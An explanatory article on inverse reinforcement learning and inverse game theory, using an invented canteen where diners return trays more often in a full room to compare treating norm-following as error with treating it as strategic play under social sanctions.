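# Inferring what people want when they follow norms and care about their self-image: inverse reinforcement learning with game-theoretic structure

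## How inverse reinforcement learning works, and where norm-following misleads it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer records the agent's behaviour, assumes it served some objective, and searches for the objective that best explains it. This objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or act according to how much the agent values it. Engineers use IRL to train machines for tasks whose objective nobody can write down, and economists use a closely related method to infer consumers' preferences.

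The usual starting point is a plain utility model, in which a single agent has fixed rewards of its own and chooses well apart from random error. The model includes no other agents. People often fit it badly because they follow social norms, which are shared standards for what behaviour is permitted that other people uphold through their expectations and responses. For example, people tip waiters in towns they will never visit again and keep promises that have become a nuisance. Such acts take money or effort and may bring no material return. An observer using the plain model can explain them only as mistakes or as an odd taste for the act itself, and either explanation can be badly wrong.

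### From reward to behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning, the forward problem, starts from a known reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process. In a state s, the agent picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In a canteen, for example, the state might be "at the table with an empty tray", and the two actions might be carrying the tray back to the rack and leaving it on the table.

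A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To find the best one, it helps to know the value of an action, written Q, which is the reward now plus the discounted value of doing as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. Q appears on both sides of the equation, so we can solve for it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The values converge to a single answer, whatever the initial guess. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

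Reinforcement learning needs a reward to start from. Chess provides one (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its economic counterpart, that cleaning a table does not. The lack of a ready-made reward in such tasks is the practical reason for inferring one from behavior.

### From behaviour back to reward

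In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising from its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. Because there are many such functions, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among them, preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

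Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave up on the single answer. They drew a four-state problem in which at least three quite different rewards, each with its high value on a different state, explain the same policy, and they concluded that the honest output is a probability distribution over rewards. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)

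The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how plausible reward R was before the observer saw the agent act. An observer with no information can use a uniform prior. If most states probably do not matter to the agent, a prior concentrated near zero makes more sense. The second factor is the likelihood, which is how probable the agent's behaviour would be if R were the true reward.

The likelihood needs a model of how an agent with a given reward chooses. Perfect choice is too brittle, since a single slip would give the true reward a probability of zero. The standard substitute is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

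P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose one of two actions is better by 1 unit. At β = 0 the agent picks it half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. To score a whole record of behaviour, the observer multiplies these probabilities together, which is valid only if the agent follows one unchanging policy throughout. The observer also assumes that the agent is not performing for the observer. Cooperative IRL, in which the person knows that a machine is learning, drops this assumption.

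Economists reach the same formula from a different assumption. In dynamic discrete choice models, the person always takes the best action, but which action is best depends partly on considerations the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden considerations follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann error to the observer. The difference matters for norms because a diner who leaves a tray behind may have slipped up or may have a bus to catch, and the formula gives the same probabilities in both cases.

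A third version applies the exponential rule to whole plans instead of single actions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for a distribution over routes that matches the drivers' observed totals (such as miles of interstate and number of left turns) and is otherwise as uniform as possible. If there are three equally good routes to one destination, and two share their first turn, a driver who chooses each action with Boltzmann error takes the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. For a one-off choice, such as what to do with a tray, the two rules give the same probabilities.

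Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips held back for testing, the route their method predicted shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Economists use a related method to forecast how people would respond to untried policies, such as a much lower tax on new cars in Denmark. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats training language models on human feedback as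 a form of IRL, because it recovers objectives that are implicit in the feedback.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The simplest ambiguity is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes in explaining Ng and Russell's work. Assuming Boltzmann rationality removes this ambiguity, because an agent with no preferences would then choose each action equally often. A diner who returns their tray four times in five is therefore evidence against a zero reward.

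Potential-based shaping is harder to get rid of. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the process ends, and use it to pad the reward for every move:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds on this result. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering, so once the discounted terms cancel, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the agent does. In the canteen, ignoring the discount, an observer could add 5 units of reward for reaching the rack and subtract 5 for walking from the rack to the street without changing any forecast. Boltzmann errors do not help the observer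 this time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that they reveal neither shaping nor any redistribution of reward among an action's chance outcomes that keeps the average the same.

The padded and original rewards give the same forecasts in the canteen as it stands, so the difference between them doesn't matter there. It matters if the manager moves the rack to the street door, so that a diner who returns a tray is already outside. An observer who has recorded the padding as a reward for *acts* still adds 5 units for returning the tray, but the penalty for walking away from the rack never applies. The padded reward now predicts a rush to return trays that the original reward does not. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that fit the same behaviour perfectly in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

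The usual fix is to assume part of the reward in advance. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state and measure the other actions against it. Rawat and Rust call this far from innocuous, because a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards even though the model fits the data just as well. Norms make it easy to get the anchor wrong.

### The trays, with numbers

In the invented canteen, carrying a tray back takes 2 units of effort. Leaving it is the anchor, worth 0, and β is 1. In a full room, 80% of diners return their trays, compared with 30% in an empty room.

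Dividing the Boltzmann probability of one action by that of the other and taking logarithms leaves a simple rule: the log of the odds equals β times the difference in value. The value of returning a tray is whatever liking the diner has for doing so, minus 2 for the effort. So:

- Full room: liking − 2 = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4, which makes the liking 2 + ln 4, about 3.39.
- Empty room: liking − 2 = ln(0.30 / 0.70), about −0.85, which makes the liking about 1.15.

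A fixed taste cannot be both. The gap is 2.23 (from the unrounded figures), and it needs an explanation.

An observer who sees only the full room will infer a liking of 3.39 and expect diners to return 80% of trays in the empty room too. Pooling equal numbers of diners from the two rooms is no better. It gives a liking of 2.20 and a forecast of 55% for both rooms, which is 25 points too low for the full room and 25 points too high for the empty one.

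Adjusting β doesn't make a fixed taste fit the data either. Boltzmann error pulls choices towards an even split but never past it, so diners with a fixed taste and a fixed effort cost must return their trays more than half the time in both rooms or less than half the time in both. These diners return them more than half the time in one room and less than half the time in the other. A difference in effort cost between the rooms probably doesn't explain this, because a full room is likely to have a queue at the rack, which would raise the cost there and leave a larger gap to explain.

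More data of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten diners finish lunch in the full room and eight return their trays. Starting from equal priors, the odds favor a liking of 3.39 over a liking of zero by about 212,000 to 1. This is overwhelming evidence for a taste if tastes are the only explanations considered. But both hypotheses leave out the other people in the room, and the observer can't detect that omission from the ratio.

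The anchor is also questionable here. Behaviour depends only on the difference in value between the two actions, so a liking of 3.39 for returning a tray and a dread of 3.39 at leaving one produce identical percentages. Setting "leave it" to zero in both rooms assumes there is no dread, but having forty people watching may change the value of leaving the tray rather than the value of returning it.

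The plain model could fit the diners' behaviour if the state included how crowded the room is, and diners had one taste for full rooms and another for empty ones. But any behaviour can be fitted, since Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always reproduce it exactly by setting each reward to the logarithm of the action's observed probability. Two tastes fitted to two percentages just restate the data. They don't predict what diners would do in a half-full room, or in a full room in a country where staff clear the tables, or show whether a diner would be glad or sorry if somebody else took the tray.

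Researchers who apply IRL to groups have run into the same problem. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that actions directly reflect personal rewards, since the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. They instead give each agent a weight on other agents' rewards, which is positive if the agent is kind and negative if it is spiteful. This approach may suit the canteen poorly, because a diner who cares about the cleaner's workload has the same reason to return the tray whether the room is full or empty.

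The gap has five competing explanations. Diners may be making a mistake, carrying back trays in a full room out of habit or because they misjudge what is at stake, when they would do better to leave them. They may be acting strategically, because other diners are likely to reproach or snub anyone who leaves a dirty table, which makes returning the tray the better choice whenever others are there. They may hold to a shared rule, which they weigh alongside their own desires and which takes effect when others who keep it are present. They may care about their image and want to look considerate to others and to themselves, much as speakers in the model of polite talk that Murthy and colleagues borrow care about how they come across as well as about being truthful and kind. Or they may act from commitment, which the economist Amartya Sen defines as acting for a reason other than one's own expected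 welfare, or from the related motive of ritual, where the prescribed form of an act matters more than any physical result and carrying the tray back is simply how people who have eaten together end a meal.

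## First view: the costly act is an error

One explanation is that returning the tray is a mistake. The diner wants what the plain utility model assumes, a lunch break without needless effort, but chooses badly. Years of school lunches may have made returning a tray automatic, so the diner still does it where it no longer has any benefit. The diner may plan only a minute ahead, or may wrongly believe that a supervisor is watching.

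There is a good case for this view, because people sometimes act against their own wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still get this person's values wrong. Keeping mistakes out of the inferred reward also helps with prediction. If a diner returns trays only because of a false belief about a supervisor, an observer who recognises this can predict that the diner will stop after learning the truth, but one who infers that the diner likes returning trays will predict no change.

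### What random error cannot do

The error has to be systematic, because Boltzmann error with β ≥ 0 never leads someone to choose the worse of two actions more than half the time. Suppose the diner gets nothing from returning a tray, so that only the 2 units of effort count. The return rate is then 50% at β = 0 and 12% at β = 1. Matching the 80% return rate in the full room would require β = −0.69, which describes a diner who favours the worse action *because* it is worse. Matching the 30% rate in the empty room would require β = +0.42, so the same diner would have to stop favouring the worse action when the room is empty.

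Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a person's behaviour gives every action some chance, and an observer assumes it follows the Boltzmann formula. The observer will infer a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the best action is also the most likely one in every state, whatever the exact percentages. A diner who returns 80% of trays against their own interest breaks this condition, so the observer will conclude that returning them is best.

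### One bias for both rooms

A systematic bias changes one part of how an agent plans. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model several biases by changing the equation for Q. A short-sighted agent ignores rewards beyond a few steps. An agent with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as nearly certain. A pessimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value), with ω negative, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives bad outcomes more weight.

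Pessimism can explain behavior in both rooms without assuming that the diner changes between them. Suppose a scolding lowers utility by 10 units. People who leave a tray are scolded 2% of the time in the full room and 0.5% of the time in the empty room, where somebody might still walk in. The true expected loss from leaving a tray is therefore 0.2 units in the full room and 0.05 in the empty one, far less than the 2 units of effort needed to return it. But a diner with ω = −0.32 acts as though the chances of a scolding were 33% and 11%. With β = 1, that diner returns 79% of trays in the full room and 29% in the empty one.

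The close fit proves little, since the cost of a scolding and ω are two numbers chosen to match two percentages. But unlike a separate taste for each room, they predict that the diner will return about half the trays in a half-full room where 1% receive a scolding. An observer can count scoldings to check whether the diner is making an error. If a third of the people who left trays really did receive one, returning the tray would be a sound strategy.

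Habit also fits the data but explains less. If a diner always returns the tray when on autopilot and otherwise chooses with β = 1, the diner must be on autopilot 77% of the time in the full room and 21% of the time in the empty one. Without an account of what triggers autopilot, perhaps the sight of other people queuing at the rack, these figures are no more useful than assuming a separate taste for each room.

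### Working backwards from a biased plan

Evans and colleagues showed how to infer preferences and biases together. Their agent walks around a small grid looking for lunch, and may have false beliefs about which places are open. It may also discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly it discounts. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are 3.4 and 3.2. Thirty days later, it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the values are 100 and 55.

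A naive agent doesn't foresee that its preferences will flip. It sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated agent expects to give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and uses Bayes' theorem to find which would have made the observed path likely.

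In one test, the agent ate donuts in two episodes out of three and took the long way to the café in the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and must treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. They describe this as a majority, but the margin of error is 7 points, so an even split is possible. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single episode, and the model could represent all but a few of them. These experiments measure only agreement with human observers, because the agent was a drawing on a grid and had no real preferences to recover.

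For the trays, this method would have to compare a diner who has a liking of 3.39 and no pessimism with one who has no liking but is pessimistic (ω = −0.32). Both predict behaviour in the full room almost equally well, and without further assumptions, no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish a bias from a reward.

### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They tested this in randomly generated mazes on 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal planner and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. They scored the inferred rewards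 by how much of the available reward an agent collected when it planned with them.

| What the observer did | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal choice | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 85–86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | −4% to 3% |

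The last row shows that a model can predict behavior well and still fail to recover the reward. One of these versions predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in altered mazes 72% of the time, compared with at most 64% for the versions that started from an optimal planner, but it recovered almost none of the reward.

Using a neural network also reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more mixed, because the exact planner recovered only 9% when the demonstrator was noisy and averaged 72% across all 12 demonstrators.

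Both successful methods make assumptions that fit the canteen poorly. One requires tasks in which the observer already knows the reward, and assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in other tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and watching someone solve a puzzle for money will reveal little about a habit triggered only at mealtimes. The other method assumes that people are close to optimal, so an observer using it will tend to interpret an 80% return rate as a wish to return trays.

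### What a wrong model costs

A person's bias can make their reward easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the observer learned 0.70 units. In 20 small random environments, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

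The pessimistic diner is informative in the same way. A perfect chooser would leave the tray whether returning it took 2 units of effort or 20. The pessimist usually returns it at 2 and almost never at 20, so an observer can infer something about the effort from whether the diner returns the tray.

But the observer has to model the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption. The study used only simulated agents, partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the observer's conclusions against it.

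In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe how such mistakes arise. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew infers that they like walking. In a worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, a conclusion that a model allowing for hyperbolic discounting never reaches. More data won't necessarily expose the mistake. If someone does 99 days of boring work for a goal they reach on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring work correctly predicts their behaviour 99% of the time.

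Researchers disagree about how large the errors can get. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They found that a wrong β is harmless because it rescales the inferred reward without changing the ranking. But with *any* error in the discount factor or in the model of how actions change the world, one can no longer guarantee a distance below 0.5, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated.

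The cause is the shaping described earlier. Shaping that cancels out at a discount factor of 0.99 leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′) on each move at 0.98. Φ can be any size, and if it is 1,000, the remainder is 10 units, five times the effort of returning a tray.

This is a worst case, and an observer who has good reason to rule out rewards with enormous hidden padding may avoid it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they find conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and a technical requirement that Hong and Bhatia don't show is commonly met.

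Work from 2026 has added more conditional guarantees. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if an expert's behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) bounds the error when every demonstrator is imperfect, and one of its bounds depends on how close some blend of their behaviour comes to optimal. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a different source of error, the learner's own imprecise beliefs about a state it can't fully observe. It finds that the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the imprecision, so making the beliefs a hundred times more accurate would cut the bias to about a tenth.

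These guarantees limit how much a mistake grows during inference, but they don't remove it. If diners have no liking for returning trays, the reward that fits the full room is already wrong by 3.39 units, which is more than the effort of returning a tray. Blending diners doesn't help much when four in five make the same error.

### Errors should fade

If returning trays is a mistake, experience should correct it. If a diner moves to the night shift and always eats alone, and the habit weakens with each pointless trip to the rack, their return rate should fall from 30% towards the 12% that random error alone would produce. A pessimist's return rate should also fall towards 12% over months without a scolding.

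Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning to act well in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one of their models, the learner has "no regret", meaning the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed policy approaches zero over time. They prove that the observer can recover the reward for some combinations of learner and method, and that no guarantee is possible for others.

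Their model makes the test sharper. Suppose the night-shift diner returns 30% of trays throughout 500 solitary meals. If leaving a tray is better by 2 units, the diner has lost 300 units, an average of 0.6 per meal, and that average isn't shrinking. Either the diner doesn't learn from experience or the observer has inferred the wrong reward.

A falling rate would be weaker evidence for the error view, because a diner who returned trays for sound strategic reasons would also stop on realising that nobody was there to object. A steady rate wouldn't rule out the error view, because the error could persist. A diner who eats alone only on Fridays renews the habit in company on the other four workdays, and one who never dares to leave a tray never finds out that nothing would happen.

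Asking the diner is quicker, but a helper that models the act as an error will misread one possible answer. The diner may be relieved to hear how rare scoldings are and start leaving trays, much as the smoker would be glad to quit. Or the diner may reply that scoldings had nothing to do with it and that people ought to clear up after themselves. The helper will treat this reply as part of the same error and go on trying to change a habit that the diner would choose to keep.

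## Second view: the costly act is a sound move in a game

Diners may be right about the risk of a scolding, which the error view supposes they overrate. On the strategic view, people who follow norms have ordinary interests, such as an easy lunch and good relations with colleagues. Following the norm serves those interests because other people reward it, punish violations and remember who did what. Returning a tray then looks irrational only if the observer's model leaves those other people out.

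### Why cooperation can pay

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Two players who meet once and care only about these payoffs will both defect.

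Now suppose they play round after round with no fixed end. They discount each further round by a factor δ (IRL researchers write γ), either because they are impatient or because they may not meet again. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, since the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well:

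5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the total is 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. The comparison is the same in every round, so a player with no reason to defect now won't have one later.

An observer who uses the plain model and counts only the current round's payoffs sees this player give up 2 units each time they cooperate. To explain why the player cooperates more than half the time, the observer must infer a liking for cooperation worth more than 2 units, and will expect the player to cooperate just as readily in a single meeting with a stranger. The player has no such liking and will usually defect in that meeting. Watching for longer doesn't help, because as long as the threat keeps both players cooperating, neither carries it out.

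### The trays as a response to sanctions

In the canteen the threat is a sanction, which can range from a reproach to exclusion. Let S be the sanction a diner expects for leaving a tray, calculated as its severity multiplied by its probability. If the diner has no liking for returning trays and β is 1, the log odds of returning one are S − 2. The observed return rates give S = 3.39 in the full room and S = 1.15 in the empty one. In the plain model these same numbers measured likings, but here they describe how other people behave. The difference of 2.23 is the extra sanction a diner expects for leaving a tray in the full room.

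If a scolding lowers a diner's utility by 10 units, as before, the chance of being scolded for leaving a tray must be 34% in the full room and about 11% in the empty room. The pessimist imagined almost the same chances, but here they have to be real. To check them, an observer has to count scoldings per tray left. If 100 people eat in the full room and 20 leave their trays, about seven scoldings are enough to support the 80% return rate. An observer who divides seven by 100 instead of 20 will wrongly conclude that the risk is trivial.

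A sanction can also be spread over many later lunches. Suppose nobody says anything about an abandoned tray, but the neighbours remember it and are slightly cooler at every later lunch, so the diner loses 0.25 units each time. For a permanent employee with δ = 0.9, this adds up to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 2.25 units, enough to account for the whole gap. A contractor whose job could end any day might have δ = 0.5 and would lose only 0.25 units in total. If the two are otherwise alike, the contractor will return about 35% of trays in the full room and the permanent employee 80%, a difference that a fixed taste for returning trays would not predict.

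### Inferring payoffs from what the players do

An observer can't work out a sanction by studying only one diner, because the sanction depends on everyone else. Inverse game theory therefore infers the payoffs of all the players together. It replaces the assumption that one agent chooses well with the assumption that the players are in or near an equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. The inverse equilibrium problem is to find payoffs that make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, given the players and the actions available to them.

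Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell approached this problem through regret in *Computational Rationalization* (2011). A player's regret is the average amount they would gain by applying some rule for changing their actions, such as "whenever you would leave the tray, return it", while everyone else acts as before. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain from such a rule. The players may coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. The better-known Nash equilibrium also requires them to act independently.

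Looking for payoffs with low regret isn't enough. Constant payoffs, the counterpart in games of the all-zero reward, make any behaviour an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing what they do. Fixing the cost of effort at 2 units doesn't remove the problem. Suppose all the diners in the full room are alike. Switching from returning to leaving would gain them 2 − S on 80% of trays, and switching from leaving to returning would gain them S − 2 on the other 20%. Both regrets are zero at S = 2, where the diners are indifferent. The same is true in the empty room, where diners return 30% of trays and leave 70%. An observer who assumes an exact equilibrium therefore infers a sanction of 2 in both rooms and misses the gap between them.

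One remedy is to assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds to the others with Boltzmann error. An indifferent diner would return half the trays, so the observer can rule out S = 2 and recover 3.39 and 1.15. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) reports that this works especially well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has only one quantal response equilibrium, and the observer can find the payoffs by solving linear equations.

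Waugh and colleagues took a different route, which doesn't commit the observer to any one set of payoffs at the start:

1. Describe each outcome by features that an observer can measure, and assume that a player's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown.
2. Calculate the regret in the observed behaviour, feature by feature.
3. Consider only predictions with no more regret than the observed behaviour under *every* possible set of weights. If a prediction fails this test for some weights, players with those weights would prefer what they actually did.
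4. Among the remaining predictions, choose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most uniform.

Waugh and colleagues proved that the third step, which nobody could check one set of weights at a time, is equivalent to the simpler condition that each regret in the predicted behaviour is a weighted average of regrets in the observed behaviour. Zero weights are no longer a problem, because a prediction also has to pass under all the other weights. The players may also be imperfect, since the observed regret doesn't have to be zero. In the resulting forecast, an outcome becomes exponentially less likely as its regret rises, and the numbers that set the rate serve as an estimate of the players' weights.

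The test simulated a rush hour in which seven drivers each chose among four routes home, giving more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mostly about travel time and a little about fuel. Waugh and colleagues computed a near-equilibrium for them and drew observations from it. After 16 observations, the method was already close to its best accuracy and more accurate than single-agent IRL fitted to each driver separately. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to do better.

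They then changed the game and predicted the drivers' behaviour without observing them again. They compared these predictions with those of a logistic model, which uses the same features but ignores regret. Lower scores are better, with uniform guessing scoring about 6.8 and the drivers' true behaviour about 2.7.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Regret and maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
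| Extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

For the new highway, the difference means the regret-based forecast assigned about three times as much probability, on a geometric average, to the outcomes that occurred. A model that assumes a fixed taste gets this kind of forecast wrong when the canteen changes. But the drivers were constructed to be near equilibrium, so the experiment can't show whether real commuters are.

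### Games that unfold over time

A model needs more than one step to represent remembered slights. A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Each agent has its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method MA-AIRL for Markov games too large to solve exactly. Their equilibrium is the pattern of behaviour that agents settle into when they take turns revising their actions, each responding with Boltzmann error to what the others are currently doing. The observer assumes that the demonstrators follow this pattern and that their rewards lead to only one such pattern. Because the probability of a whole pattern is too hard to compute, Yu and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of each agent's action given the others' actions. They prove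 that, as the data grow without limit, this shortcut gives the same answer as the full probability would.

To find the rewards, the method trains two neural networks for each agent. One generates behaviour, and the other learns to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrations. The second network contains a reward estimate and a separate potential-based shaping term, which is meant to keep shaping effects out of the reward estimate. The first network trains on the second's output until its behaviour is hard to tell from the demonstrations.

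Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In another, a speaker guided a listener to the right landmark. In the third, one agent headed for a landmark while an adversary worked out which one and tried to block the way. On this competitive task, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an imitation method that doesn't recover rewards explicitly. This is a clear improvement, but a good deal of the reward remains unexplained, even though the demonstrators were artificial agents trained on known rewards.

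A simpler formulation comes from Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*. They treat inference itself as a contest between two imaginary players. One picks the payoff parameters θ to make the observed behaviour x look stable. The other picks an alternative yᵢ for each agent i to make it look unstable:

min over θ, max over y of Σ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)]

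Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff and x₋ᵢ is what everyone else did. Each term is what one agent could gain by changing only its own action, so the total is zero exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium. The observer has to rule out constant payoffs in advance by fixing the form of uᵢ, for example as a firm's profit with unknown costs. If each agent's payoff is concave in its own action and each gain is convex in θ, standard methods solve the problem in a reasonable time. A similar guarantee holds for Markov games under further assumptions.

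Goktas and colleagues generated 500 artificial economies of each of several kinds and tried to recover their parameters. In one kind of market, where the value of a purchase rises in proportion to its quantity, they recovered the buyers' budgets every time. When they also had to infer what the buyers valued, they recovered the true parameters in only 12% of cases. Yet under the parameters they inferred, agents could gain just 0.012 units on average by departing from the observed behaviour, so payoffs can be wrong and still explain behaviour almost perfectly.

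They also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers and consumers, and forecast hourly prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical method. As they describe the test, however, they trained both models on data up to December 2018 and began the test period in January 2018, so the training data included part of the test period.

MA-AIRL has to try out its policies in the environment while it learns, which for a canteen would require a simulator that nobody has. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learns from a fixed record of behaviour instead. It gives each agent a belief about what the others will do and values an action by averaging over that belief, without computing an equilibrium. A diner who believes there is a 34% chance of a 10-unit scolding values leaving a tray at −3.4, whether or not the other diners are in equilibrium.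 The agent then chooses with Boltzmann error.

Zhang and colleagues represent reward as a weighted sum of features of the state an agent reaches. For each action, the method estimates the discounted future total of each feature. Training adjusts these totals and the weights so that recorded actions score higher than alternatives and the totals are consistent from one step to the next, as Q-values are in the single-agent case.

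The method assumes more than it seems to, because it estimates each agent's belief from what the others did and so treats beliefs as accurate. With two agents, accurate beliefs and Boltzmann responses together are a quantal response equilibrium, though the observer never has to solve for one or assume that it is unique. The method would still give wrong results for a diner with an exaggerated fear of scoldings, and Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work.

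On simulated tasks with few possible moves, the rewards they inferred matched the true ones better than MA-AIRL's did, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.64 when two agents had to cover two landmarks. They also applied the method to five pairs of mice that got a reward only by going to the same zone together. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The inferred reward for leaders depended mainly on where they were, while followers had a stronger inferred reward for being close to their partner (p = 0.026).

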